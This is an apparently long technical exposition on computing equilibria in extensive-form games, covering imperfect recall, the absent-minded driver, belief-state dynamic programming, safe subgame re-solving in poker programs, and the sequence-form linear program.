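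A pure strategy in this game assigns true or false to every variable, and its expected payoff is the share of clauses it satisfies. The player can therefore guarantee a payoff of 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A player with perfect recall could set a variable differently depending on which variables came before it, so a strategy would no longer correspond to a single assignment, and a best strategy would be easy to compute.

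Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the one-player problem remains NP-hard even to approximate within any constant error below 1/8, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This threshold is consistent with the game above, where setting each variable by a coin flip already satisfies each clause with probability 7/8.

Researchers have practical reasons to study forgetful players. A team whose members cannot communicate, such as a partnership in bridge, behaves like one player who forgets what the other members know. Poker programs also discard some information about the past to make the game smaller.

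### The absent-minded driver

A more extreme kind of forgetting occurs when a path enters the same information set twice. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver's route has two identical exits, and at each one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1.

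Since the driver cannot tell the exits apart, the probability c of continuing must be the same at both. As *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) sets out, the expected payoff is

u(c) = c² + 4c(1 − c) = 4c − 3c²

The maximum is 4/3, at c = 2/3. The two pure strategies earn 0 and 1, so no mixed strategy can earn more than 1. This behavioral strategy therefore does better than every mixed strategy, which is impossible with perfect recall.

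The payoff is no longer multilinear because c appears squared. This function is still concave, but the payoff on a longer road may not be. In a version by Tewolde and colleagues, the driver earns 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, and 0 otherwise. The payoff 6c²(1 − c) has a maximum of 8/9 at c = 2/3 but is convex when c is below 1/3. A driver who always exits earns 0 and cannot gain by continuing at just one junction, because they would exit at the next.

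### Games as polynomials

These payoffs are polynomials in the player's probabilities. Conversely, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) proved in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* that every polynomial is the expected payoff of some one-player game with one information set for each variable.

The polynomial 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1 illustrates the construction. Chance picks one of its four terms with probability 1/4 each. The player then makes one decision for each factor in the term, so x² requires two decisions in the information set for x, and xy requires one decision in each set. If the player leaves the path at any decision, the payoff is 0. Otherwise it is four times the term's coefficient, which gives payoffs of 12, 20, −32 and −4. The expected payoff is the original polynomial. Maximizing a player's payoff under imperfect recall is therefore as hard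 as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over probabilities.

Gimbert and colleagues also showed how the problem's complexity depends on whether a path can enter an information set more than once. If no path can, the polynomial is multilinear and some pure strategy is optimal, but deciding whether the player can reach a given payoff is still NP-complete. If paths can repeat information sets, this decision problem is complete for ∃ℝ, a class at least as hard as NP. ∃ℝ contains the problems that can be efficiently reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

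Games with perfect recall are easy because their polynomials have a nested structure in addition to being multilinear. In player 1's payoff 3 − x + 2xz, setting x = 0 eliminates z, because B makes the later decision irrelevant. By contrast, suppose a player must make the same choice twice but forgets the first choice. If the player goes left with probability x the first time and z the second, the choices match with probability xz + (1 − x)(1 − z), and neither x = 0 nor x = 1 eliminates z. Gimbert and colleagues gave a polynomial-time test for the nested structure. If a polynomial passes, an algorithm can convert it into a game with perfect recall and maximize it quickly.

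### Two players with imperfect recall

With two players, the optimal probabilities and the payoff they guarantee can be irrational. In a game constructed by Gimbert and colleagues, one player chooses 0 or 1 twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. The opponent then chooses 0 or 1 without seeing either choice. The forgetful player earns 2 if all three choices are 0, 1 if all three are 1, and 0 otherwise. This player can guarantee an expected payoff of at most 6 − 4√2, or about 0.34, by choosing 0 with probability √2 − 1 each time. If the player could remember the first choice and match it, the guarantee would be 2/3.

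An equilibrium may also fail to exist. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot succeeds only if the two choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. In an equilibrium, neither player could favor one side. But against a goalkeeper who jumps left or right with equal probability, the shooter earns 1 by choosing the same side both times and 0 by flipping a coin at each decision. Both pure strategies are therefore best responses, but the strategy halfway between them is not, and this lack of convexity is why the game has no equilibrium.

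The shoot-out does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which the shooter plays "left twice" or "right twice" with equal probability. Whether to allow mixed strategies depends on the application. Kuhn argued that behavioral strategies are more natural for forgetful players because they require no memory, a point that *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) repeats. But the members of a team can agree on a random plan before the game, which a mixed strategy describes well.

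The choice between behavioral and mixed strategies also affects how hard the problem is. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied zero-sum games in which both players can forget but always know how many moves have occurred. They proved that finding the best guarantee in behavioral strategies is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ problems typically involve deciding whether some choice succeeds against every possible reply, whereas NP problems typically involve deciding only whether some choice succeeds. With mixed strategies, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, a class between NP and Σ₂ᵖ. It contains the problems solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that can get the answer to any NP question in a single step. Tewolde and colleagues showed that deciding whether an equilibrium in behavioral strategies exists is also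 Σ₂ᵖ-complete, for a version of the question that allows a small error.

For mixed strategies, a change of variables is still possible. Carminati and colleagues convert the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, in which a player chooses an action for every information set where they might currently be. The new game can be exponentially larger, but by merging situations with the same possible positions, they reduce the description to roughly N(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹ entries, where N is the number of points in the original tree, b is the largest number of actions at any point and k measures how much the player can forget. The method is therefore practical when k is small.

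In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) define the value of recall for a single decision maker as the largest factor by which perfect recall could raise the best attainable payoff, over all nonnegative payoffs at the ends of the tree. Deciding whether this value reaches a given threshold is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if no path repeats an information set. The corresponding problem for perfect information, where the decision maker already has perfect recall, is NP-complete. This second problem is hard because of the search over all possible payoffs, since a player with perfect recall can find a best strategy for any particular payoffs in polynomial time.

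In practice, solvers for these problems often find something weaker than a best response. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built 61 one-player test problems and found that Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum when it finishes, failed on all but tiny instances. They instead searched for strategies that no change at a single decision can improve. Regret matching, a learning rule that favors actions that would have done better in the past, found such strategies faster than gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and with payoffs at least as high. These strategies may still not be best responses. For example, against R and Y, Player 1 cannot improve on the combination of B and a by changing a single decision, but it earns 3 when 4 is possible.

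## What dynamic programming can and cannot do

Dynamic programming solves a series of decisions backward. It finds the best last decision in every situation, records its value, and uses the recorded values to choose earlier decisions. In the example game, if player 2 chooses R and player 3 chooses Y, player 1 can first work out that b yields 4 and a yields 2. A is therefore worth 4, more than the 3 from B.

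Dynamic programming solves any finite game with perfect information, and it finds a best response in any game with perfect recall. It doesn't directly find equilibria when information is hidden, because the value of a late decision can then depend on how the players behaved earlier.

### Backward induction and subgames

In games with perfect information, dynamic programming is called backward induction. It starts at decision points where every move ends the game and picks the move that gives the player moving there the highest payoff. It then replaces each of these decision points with the payoffs from the chosen move, and repeats until it reaches the root.

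Suppose player 3 in the example game could see whether play came through b or B. Player 3 would choose N after b and Y after B. At the later decision, player 1 would choose a, which earns 2, over b, which would now earn 0. Player 2 would therefore choose L, and player 1 would open with B, which earns 3, over A, which earns 1.

This version of the game also has a Nash equilibrium that backward induction rules out. In it, player 1 plans A and a, player 2 plans L, and player 3 plans N after both b and B. Player 1 gets 1 and would get 0 from B. But player 3 would give up a payoff of 3 by playing N after B, so the threat to do so is empty. Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium in 1965 to exclude such threats. A subgame starts at a single decision point, contains everything that follows it, and does not split any information set. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if it is also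 a Nash equilibrium within every subgame.

Backward induction can also handle some hidden information if it solves whole subgames. It finds an equilibrium of each of the smallest subgames, replaces each subgame with its equilibrium payoffs and continues toward the root. Von Stengel suggests simplifying a tree this way before applying other methods.

The only subgame of the original example game is the whole game, so there is no smaller subgame to solve first. A subgame starting at (A) or (A, R) would split player 3's information set, because it would include the history (A, R, b) but not (B). Neither (A, R, b) nor (B) can start a subgame, because player 3 cannot tell them apart. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, including those in which player 1 opens with A because player 3 would probably answer B with N.

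### Best responses to fixed opponents

Dynamic programming can handle hidden information if the opponents' strategies are fixed, since their moves then work like chance moves with known probabilities. With perfect recall, every history in a player's information set contains the same earlier moves by that player. These moves contribute the same factor to each history's probability, so they don't affect the histories' relative probabilities. The player can therefore evaluate later decisions before choosing earlier ones.

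The calculation has three steps:

1. For each ending, multiply the player's payoff by the probabilities of all chance moves and opponents' moves on the way there. Leave out the player's own moves.
2. At each of the player's last information sets, add up these weighted payoffs for each action. Choose the action with the highest total and record that total as the value of the set.
3. Move to earlier information sets. An action's total is now the weighted payoffs of the endings that follow it without another decision by the player, plus the recorded values of the player's next information sets.

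Each move in the tree enters the calculation a fixed number of times, so the running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

When r = 5/8 and y = 3/4 in the example game, b is worth 4 × 3/4 = 3 at the later decision and a is worth 2, so player 1 should choose b. Player 2 leads play there with probability 5/8, so the decision contributes 5/8 × 3 = 15/8 to the value of A. The case where player 2 chooses L adds 3/8 × 1, making A worth 9/4. B is also worth 3 × 3/4 = 9/4, so player 1 can open with either move or randomize.

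Player 1's payoff is a nonconvex function of x and z, but the calculation avoids this difficulty by solving for z before x. Von Stengel expresses the same recursion as a linear program. Each information set gets a value at least as large as the total for each of its actions, and the program minimizes the value at the start.

The calculation selects b even if player 1 opens with B and never reaches the later decision. An ordinary best response could then include any z. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses the term counterfactual best response for a best response that also maximizes the player's value at unreached information sets.

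### Beliefs that depend on earlier play

In an equilibrium, no player's strategy is fixed in advance. Let m be player 3's belief that play came through A, R and b, so 1 − m is the probability of B. N is worth 5m to player 3 and Y is worth 3(1 − m), so player 3 prefers N if m is above 3/8 and Y if it is below.

Bayes' rule gives the belief as the probability of one history divided by the probability of reaching the information set at all:

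m = xrz / (xrz + 1 − x)

In the equilibrium where x = 24/49, r = 5/8 and z = 1, the numerator is 15/49 and the denominator is 40/49, so m = 3/8. At this value player 3 is indifferent, and so is willing to choose Y with probability 3/4. But players 1 and 2 are willing to use these values of x and r only because y is 3/4. A backward calculation requires m to choose y, but m depends on moves that cannot be chosen without y.

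Guessing a belief and correcting it may not help. If the guess is m = 0, player 3 chooses Y. By backward induction, player 1 then prefers b, player 2 prefers R and player 1 opens with A, which makes m = 1. Player 3 then switches to N, so player 1 prefers a, player 2 prefers L and player 1 still opens with A. Play no longer reaches player 3, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

One can instead try every value of y. Fixing y turns the rest of the example into a game with perfect information, which backward induction solves.

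| Probability y | Player 1's later move | Player 2's move | Player 1's opening | Belief m | Player 3's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | a | L | A | Undefined | Depends on belief |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | a | L | B | 0 | Y |
| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | b | L | B | 0 | Y |
| Above 3/4 | b | R | A | 1 | N |

In the last three rows, player 3's best reply contradicts the value of y that produced it. But at y = 3/4, player 2 is indifferent between L and R. Setting r = 5/8 makes player 1 indifferent too, and x = 24/49 then gives player 3 the belief of 3/8 needed to randomize.

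The first row contains the equilibria in which player 1 opens with A and player 2 chooses L. The equilibria with B and Y are missing from the table because they require player 2 to choose R with probability at most 2/3, whereas player 2 should always choose R if y = 1 and player 1 would choose b. They are still Nash equilibria because player 2 never gets to move when player 1 opens with B.

The search over y works because only one information set in the example has more than one history. In Kuhn poker, all twelve information sets do, so a similar search would have to cover behavior at many of them at once.

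Unreached information sets cause a separate problem. Suppose players 1 and 2 intend to play A, a and L but make each unintended move with probability 0.01. Reaching player 3 through b takes two mistakes and through B takes only one, so m is about 0.01 and Y is better. If the probability of choosing B by mistake is instead 0.0001, m is about 1/2 and N is better. The intended play is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the belief. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, requires beliefs to be limits of beliefs calculated this way as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero, but there may be several such limits.

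### Nash equilibrium in terms of beliefs

The textbook *Microeconomic Theory*, by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, uses beliefs to characterize Nash equilibrium in its Proposition 9.C.1. A profile of behavioral strategies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if there is a system of beliefs that meets two conditions:

- At every information set that play reaches with positive probability, the player who moves there cannot gain by changing their strategy from that point on, given their belief and the other players' strategies.
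- The beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

The first condition compares entire continuations, so it rules out the profile with B, a, R and Y, which is an equilibrium of the agent normal form but not of the game. The proposition places no conditions on decisions at unreached information sets, so z can take any value in the equilibria with B and Y.

Cao and Dang object that the first condition still requires players to maximize nonconvex payoffs, which leads to dynamic programming problems. This objection is weak when the task is to check a proposed equilibrium, because the backward calculation above solves each of these problems in time proportional to the size of the tree, and one pass per player covers all the relevant information sets.

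The objection has more force when the equilibrium is still unknown. In the example, the best payoff player 1 can get after opening with A is

(1 − r) + r × max(2, 4y)

This expression must be consistent with values of r and y that depend on player 1's choices. In a larger game, a maximum at one information set can contain the maxima at later ones, and all of them belong to a single fixed-point problem. The maximum also has a kink at y = 1/2, which makes it awkward for methods that follow smooth curves. Cao and Dang therefore replace the nested maxima with separate conditions at each information set, using a second strategy profile to record the best continuations.

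### Dynamic programming over plans

Another remedy is to enlarge the state, the summary of the past that a dynamic program carries from one stage to the next. Much of this work uses partially observable stochastic games, in which players act simultaneously over a series of stages. After each stage, each player receives a reward and a private observation of the game's changing state. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) notes that these games are equivalent to a large class of well-behaved extensive-form games.

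With only one player, the player's belief about the hidden state is a sufficient summary of the past. Several players have no shared belief, because each has seen something different. To handle this, *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) extends each player's belief to cover the other players' future plans as well as the hidden state.

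A workshop version of the paper, by Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, describes the algorithm, which starts with plans for the last stage and lengthens them one stage at a time. A longer plan consists of a first action and, for each possible observation, one of the existing shorter plans. The algorithm then deletes any plan if, for every belief, some other plan does at least as well. Deleting one player's plans leaves the other players less to consider, which may allow more deletions.

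With two actions and two observations, the number of plans over four stages would be 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 if none were deleted, the same rapid growth as in the alternating tree used to test the reduced normal form. Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on two devices that share a communication channel and must avoid sending messages at the same time. On a computer with two gigabytes of memory, listing every plan worked for only three stages. The algorithm completed a fourth, where it kept about 1% of the plans in the full list, but the number of plans still grew quickly.

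The method is equivalent to repeatedly deleting strategies from the normal form if another strategy, possibly mixed, is always at least as good, but it never writes out the normal form. If all players have the same payoffs, it finds an optimal solution. Otherwise it only narrows down the strategies, and another method has to find an equilibrium among those that remain. Deleting strategies may not simplify the game tree either, because, as *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out, other strategies may still use every action in a deleted one.

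### Distributions over private information as states

Programs for chess and Go search a few moves ahead and use an estimated value for each position where the search stops. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin et al., 2020) shows why this fails when information is hidden. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, player 2 moves second without seeing player 1's choice, and the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to play rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. When player 2 plays this strategy, all three choices are worth zero to player 1, which gives a search based on these values no basis for preferring the correct mixture to always choosing rock. But if player 1 always chose rock, player 2 would respond with paper and the value of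 rock would fall to −1.

Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016) explain in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* that the best decisions at a stage depend on the strategies used at all earlier stages, which a backward calculation has not yet chosen. They prove that a probability distribution over both players' private histories contains everything about past strategies that affects the rest of the game, so a dynamic program can assign a value to each distribution.

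Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a card game in which each of two players holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, 156 numbers in total. The referee then draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each player holds each card. If the players' strategies are common knowledge, the modified game is strategically identical to the original, but it has perfect information.

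A position in the new game, called a public belief state, consists of the public history and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. Backward induction is possible in principle, but there are infinitely many positions and the players choose from a continuous range of actions. Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, estimates the values of positions with a neural network that it trains by playing against itself. They proved that the method converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

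Mathematicians use a similar construction for repeated games in which each player has a private type. In *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (2021), a state includes a belief about each player's type, and an action specifies a mixed choice for every type. The value of the game is the only bounded function that satisfies a recursive equation over these states.

### What the value of a belief state leaves out

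Brown and Sandholm's Coin Toss game shows how such a value function works. Only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 then chooses either to sell the coin or to play. Selling is worth $0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and −$0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The game is zero-sum.

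Let p be the probability of heads given that player 1 has chosen to play. Guessing heads gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 − 2p, and guessing tails gives 2p − 1. Player 2 chooses the guess that is worse for player 1, so the value of this state to player 1 is

V(p) = −|2p − 1|

The function peaks at zero when p = 1/2 and falls linearly on either side. Wiggers and colleagues proved that this concavity holds generally in two-player zero-sum games. The value to player 1 is concave in the probabilities of player 1's private histories, provided the distribution of player 2's private histories given each of player 1's is held fixed. The corresponding function for player 2's histories is convex. An algorithm can use this structure to estimate the value of one distribution from the values of others.

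Player 1 can now choose an opening strategy by looking ahead to V. If player 1 plays with probability s after heads and t after tails, the expected payoff of the whole game is

(t − s)/4 − |t − s|/2

Player 1 achieves the maximum, zero, by choosing s = t. Player 2 then faces p = 1/2, where every way of guessing gives player 1 an expected payoff of zero. The value of the state is correct, but player 2 can't work out how to guess from it. If player 2 always guessed heads, player 1 could average $0.75 by selling after heads and playing after tails. To hold player 1 to zero, player 2 must guess heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 3/4. Playing is then worth $0.50 after heads and −$0.50 after tails, the same as selling.

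If selling instead paid $0.50 after tails and −$0.50 after heads, player 2's best probabilities would be reversed, even though the guessing game would be the same. So the best way to play the guessing game depends on the payoffs for selling, even when player 1 doesn't sell.

ReBeL therefore learns a separate value for each piece of private information a player might have, such as each card. Brown and colleagues proved that these values correspond to slopes of the value function. At the peak of V, many slopes are possible, each corresponding to a different way for player 2 to guess.

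Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, proved that the public information in a game is both necessary and sufficient context for computing these value functions. They also showed that the correct values are not always unique, which could make them hard for a neural network to learn, but this caused no trouble in tests on three games. Their search produced strategies that were hard to exploit if and only if the network's values were close to optimal.

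### Re-solving part of a game safely

No-limit Texas hold'em for two players has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a program to solve in full. Programs instead compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and improve parts of it during play. Researchers in this area use "subgame" in a broader sense than Selten's. A subgame can begin with several histories, as long as it contains everything that follows them and does not split an information set. In poker, it usually consists of everything that can follow a given series of bets and public cards.

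The simplest approach assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose that in a blueprint for Coin Toss, player 1 plays with probability 3/4 after heads and 1/2 after tails. The coin is heads with probability 3/5 whenever player 1 plays, so a program that solves the subgame for player 2 always guesses heads. Brown and Sandholm call this approach unsafe because the resulting strategy can be easier to exploit than the blueprint it replaces.

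Safe re-solving adds constraints. The Resolving method modifies the subgame so that player 1 learns the outcome of the coin and then either enters the subgame or leaves with a fixed payoff, equal to the most that player 1 could have earned in the subgame against player 2's blueprint strategy. Player 2 can always make entering no better than leaving by following the blueprint, so the solution never gives player 1 more than the blueprint did for either outcome of the coin. A variant called Maxmargin considers how far player 1's payoff falls below the blueprint value for each outcome, and makes the smaller of the two reductions as large as possible.

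In the blueprint, player 2 guesses heads with probability 1/2, guesses tails with probability 1/4, and otherwise forfeits, which pays $1 to player 1. The last column shows player 1's average payoff from responding optimally in the whole game.

| Player 2's strategy | Guess heads | Guess tails | Playing after heads | Playing after tails | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
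| Unsafe solution | 1 | 0 | −$1 | $1 | $0.75 |
| One Resolving solution | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0 | $0 | $0.25 |
| Maxmargin solution | 5/8 | 3/8 | −$0.25 | $0.25 | $0.375 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 3/4 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |

Safety guarantees only that the new strategy is no worse than the blueprint. The blueprint is a solution to the Resolving problem, so player 2 might keep forfeiting a quarter of the time. The constraints also rule out the equilibrium strategy, because playing after heads is worth $0.50 under that strategy and nothing under the blueprint.

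Brown and Sandholm's Reach method loosens the constraints to account for what the opponent gave up to enter the subgame. A player 1 who plays after heads has given up $0.50 from selling, so player 2 can let playing be worth up to $0.50, and the equilibrium strategy satisfies the constraints. But if player 1 had sold, the program might have re-solved that branch too and changed the value of selling. Several subgames may also depend on the same forgone value, and they must then divide the slack among them. These techniques were an important part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em.

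Choosing among the safe solutions is still an active research problem. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) showed that solutions with the same value in the modified subgame can differ greatly in how exploitable they are in the full game. It also disproved the common belief that Maxmargin is always better than Resolving. In Coin Toss, too, the Resolving solution in the table limits player 1 to $0.25, while the Maxmargin solution allows $0.375. Obscuro, a 2025 program that plays dark chess (chess with partly hidden positions) at a superhuman level, solves both the Resolving and Maxmargin versions and uses a heuristic to choose between them.

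Kubíček and colleagues propose an equilibrium refinement that makes the opponent enter the subgame with a small positive probability from each starting situation, so that the solution responds sensibly even where the opponent would prefer to leave. They set the relative sizes of these probabilities according to the blueprint. In tests on small versions of Goofspiel, hold'em and liar's dice, the refinement cut exploitability by more than half in some cases. With Resolving, it performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept the safety guarantee.

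However, the gain depends on the blueprint. In the Coin Toss blueprint, player 1 enters more often after heads, so the refinement leads player 2 to guess heads with probability 3/4 and tails with probability 1/4. This eliminates the forfeits, but player 1 can still earn $0.50 on average, the same as against the blueprint.

### Several equilibrium values for one state

Most of these results require two players with opposite payoffs. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, so a dynamic program can store one number for each public belief state. In general-sum games, where the players' payoffs need not be opposite, a state can have many equilibrium values.

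Suppose a larger game lets player 1 choose between a certain payoff of 2 and entering the example game. The three types of equilibrium in the example game give player 1 payoffs of 3, 1 and 9/4. Player 1 should enter if the players would follow an equilibrium that gives 3 or 9/4, and should take the 2 if they would follow one that gives 1. A dynamic program would have to keep every equilibrium payoff of every subgame, or choose one equilibrium for each subgame and miss any solution that depends on another. If the players re-solve a subgame separately, they may also choose different equilibria.

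Adding beliefs to the state doesn't solve this. In the example game, with m as the state at player 3's decision, player 3 chooses Y if m is below 3/8, and player 1's payoff after B is 3. If m is above 3/8, player 3 chooses N and player 1 gets 0. At exactly 3/8, every value of y is optimal for player 3, so player 1's payoff can be anything from 0 to 3. The equilibrium in which all three players randomize requires y = 3/4, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of 9/4. This value of y is the one that makes player 2 indifferent between L and R earlier in the game, and it can't be determined from player 3's decision alone.

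The other methods also lose their guarantees. Safe re-solving limits the opponent's payoff, which protects a player only if the opponent's gain is the player's loss. Deleting plans from the end of the game can remove Nash equilibria that depend on empty threats. In the version of the example where player 3 sees the earlier moves, this method would delete all plans with N after B, which would remove the equilibrium in which player 1 opens with A. Bernstein and colleagues left open whether a dynamic program could delete only strategies that are strictly or weakly dominated in the whole game.

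Search can still work well without these guarantees. Pluribus, a poker program that beat elite professionals in games with more than two players, searched a limited number of moves ahead and let each player choose among several precomputed strategies for the rest of the game. But computing an equilibrium of a general-sum game requires a method that determines early and late decisions together.

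## The sequence form

The sequence form describes a game by lists of each player's own moves instead of by complete plans. Its size is proportional to the size of the game tree, and each player's payoff is linear in that player's own variables. In a two-player game, the equilibrium conditions form a single system that determines early and late decisions together.

### Sequences and realization plans

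A sequence is the list of a player's own actions on the path from the root to a point in the tree. With perfect recall, all histories in an information set h contain the same sequence for the player who moves there, written σₕ. Each action c at h extends this sequence to σₕc. A player therefore has one sequence for every action at their information sets, plus the empty sequence ∅. In the example game, player 1 has five sequences: ∅, A, B, Aa and Ab. Players 2 and 3 have three each.

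A realization plan gives each sequence σ a weight w(σ), which is the product of the player's own move probabilities along it. For player 1, w(A) = x, w(B) = 1 − x, w(Aa) = x(1 − z) and w(Ab) = xz. The weights of any realization plan are nonnegative and satisfy

w(∅) = 1

Σ_c w(σₕc) = w(σₕ) for every information set h of the player

For player 1, these equations are w(A) + w(B) = 1 and w(Aa) + w(Ab) = w(A). All the weight that reaches an information set is divided among the actions there.

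The converse also holds: any nonnegative weights that satisfy the equations come from a behavioral strategy. To recover the probability of an action c at h, one divides two weights:

β(c) = w(σₕc) / w(σₕ)

The equations ensure that the probabilities at each information set add up to 1. If w(σₕ) is zero, the ratio is undefined, but the player's own earlier moves then prevent play from reaching h, so the probabilities at h can be arbitrary.

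A mixed strategy's realization plan assigns each sequence the total probability of the pure strategies that contain it. The earlier mixed strategy, with probabilities 0.1 for Aa, 0.3 for Ab, 0.4 for Ba and 0.2 for Bb, gives w(A) = 0.4, w(B) = 0.6, w(Aa) = 0.1 and w(Ab) = 0.3. Two mixed strategies have the same realization plan exactly when they produce the same play against every strategy of the other players, so realization plans remove the redundancy of the normal form.

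Player 1's realization plans form a triangle whose corners are the reduced plans B, Aa and Ab. For a player with thirty parallel choices between two actions, the set of realization plans has more than a billion corners, but 61 sequences and 31 equations are enough to describe it.

### A linear payoff

Player 1's payoff in the example game contained the product xz. In terms of realization weights, it is

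u₁ = (1 − r)w(A) + 2r w(Aa) + 4ry w(Ab) + 3y w(B)

For fixed r and y, this is linear. At r = 5/8 and y = 3/4, the equations for the weights simplify it to

u₁ = 9/4 − (5/8)w(Aa)

Player 1's best responses are the realization plans with w(Aa) = 0, which form the edge of the triangle between B and Ab. This set is convex, unlike the L-shaped set of best responses in terms of x and z.

The same change of variables works for every player in every game with perfect recall. Each ending adds its payoff, multiplied by the chance probabilities and one weight for each player, to the expected payoff. The expected payoff is therefore linear in each player's own weights, so each player's best responses form a convex set. Applying Kakutani's theorem directly to realization plans then proves that an equilibrium exists.

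### The best-response program and its dual

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. In a two-player zero-sum game, three steps lead from a player's best response to a linear program for an equilibrium.

Let w be player 1's realization plan and v be player 2's. For a sequence σ of player 1 and a sequence τ of player 2, let g(σ, τ) be the sum of player 1's payoffs at the endings where both players have followed these sequences, each multiplied by the probability of the chance moves. Most pairs lead to no ending and have g(σ, τ) = 0. Player 1's expected payoff is

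Σ g(σ, τ) w(σ) v(τ), with the sum running over all pairs of sequences

The first step fixes player 2's plan v. Each of player 1's sequences then has a fixed coefficient G(σ) = Σ_τ g(σ, τ)v(τ), and a best response solves the program

maximize Σ_σ G(σ)w(σ), where w is a realization plan

The second step replaces this program with its dual. Every linear program has a dual program with one variable for each constraint of the original. If the original is a maximization, every allowed solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the maximum, and the lowest such bound equals the maximum. Here, the dual has a variable U(h) for each of player 1's information sets and a variable U₀ for the start of the game:

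minimize U₀, subject to

U₀ ≥ G(∅) + Σ U(h), summed over player 1's first information sets

U(h) ≥ G(σₕc) + Σ U(h′), for every action c at every h, summed over player 1's next information sets h′ after σₕc

These are the inequalities of the backward calculation. G(σₕc) is the total weighted payoff of the endings that follow c without another decision by player 1, and the sum adds the values of that player's next decisions. The dual variables are therefore values of information sets, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach them.

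In the example game, let U₁ be the value of player 1's decision at the root and U₂ the value of the later one. When r = 5/8 and y = 3/4, action a requires U₂ ≥ 5/4, and b requires U₂ ≥ 15/8. At the root, A requires U₁ ≥ 3/8 + U₂, and B requires U₁ ≥ 9/4. The smallest U₁ that satisfies these inequalities is 9/4, with U₂ = 15/8, which are the same values that the backward calculation produced.

The dual minimizes only the value at the start, so its solution can include too high a value for an information set that player 1 has no reason to approach. Suppose that r = 1/3 and y = 1. Then B earns 3 and A is worth 2/3 + U₂. The best later action, b, is worth 4/3, but U₂ can be anything from 4/3 to 7/3 without raising U₁ above 3.

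### The linear program for zero-sum games

In the third step, player 2's plan becomes a variable again. In a zero-sum game, player 2 wants to make player 1's best-response payoff as small as possible. The first program is unsuitable for this because its objective multiplies w by v. The dual doesn't contain w, and its inequalities are linear in U and v together. Player 2 can therefore choose both at once:

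minimize U₀, subject to

the inequalities of the dual, with G(σ) = Σ_τ g(σ, τ)v(τ)

v(∅) = 1, Σ_c v(σₕc) = v(σₕ) for every information set h of player 2, and v ≥ 0

The solution gives player 2 a plan that minimizes the highest expected payoff player 1 can achieve. The dual of this combined program gives player 1 a plan that maximizes player 1's guaranteed expected payoff. By duality these two payoffs are equal, so the two plans form an equilibrium and the shared payoff is the value of the game.

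The combined program expresses player 1's backward calculation as inequalities in which player 2's moves are unknowns. This avoids the circularity that stopped dynamic programming, because a solver finds player 2's early and late moves together with the values of player 1's decisions and doesn't need a belief before it can evaluate a move.

The program has one variable for each of player 2's sequences, one for each of player 1's information sets, and one for the start. The numbers of variables and constraints are both proportional to the size of the tree, so standard linear programming algorithms solve the program in time polynomial in that size. In *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, Miltersen and Sørensen mention two applications to poker from the 2000s. One research group solved simplified versions of two-player Texas hold'em with about ten million positions each, and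 another solved Rhode Island hold'em, a smaller poker game.

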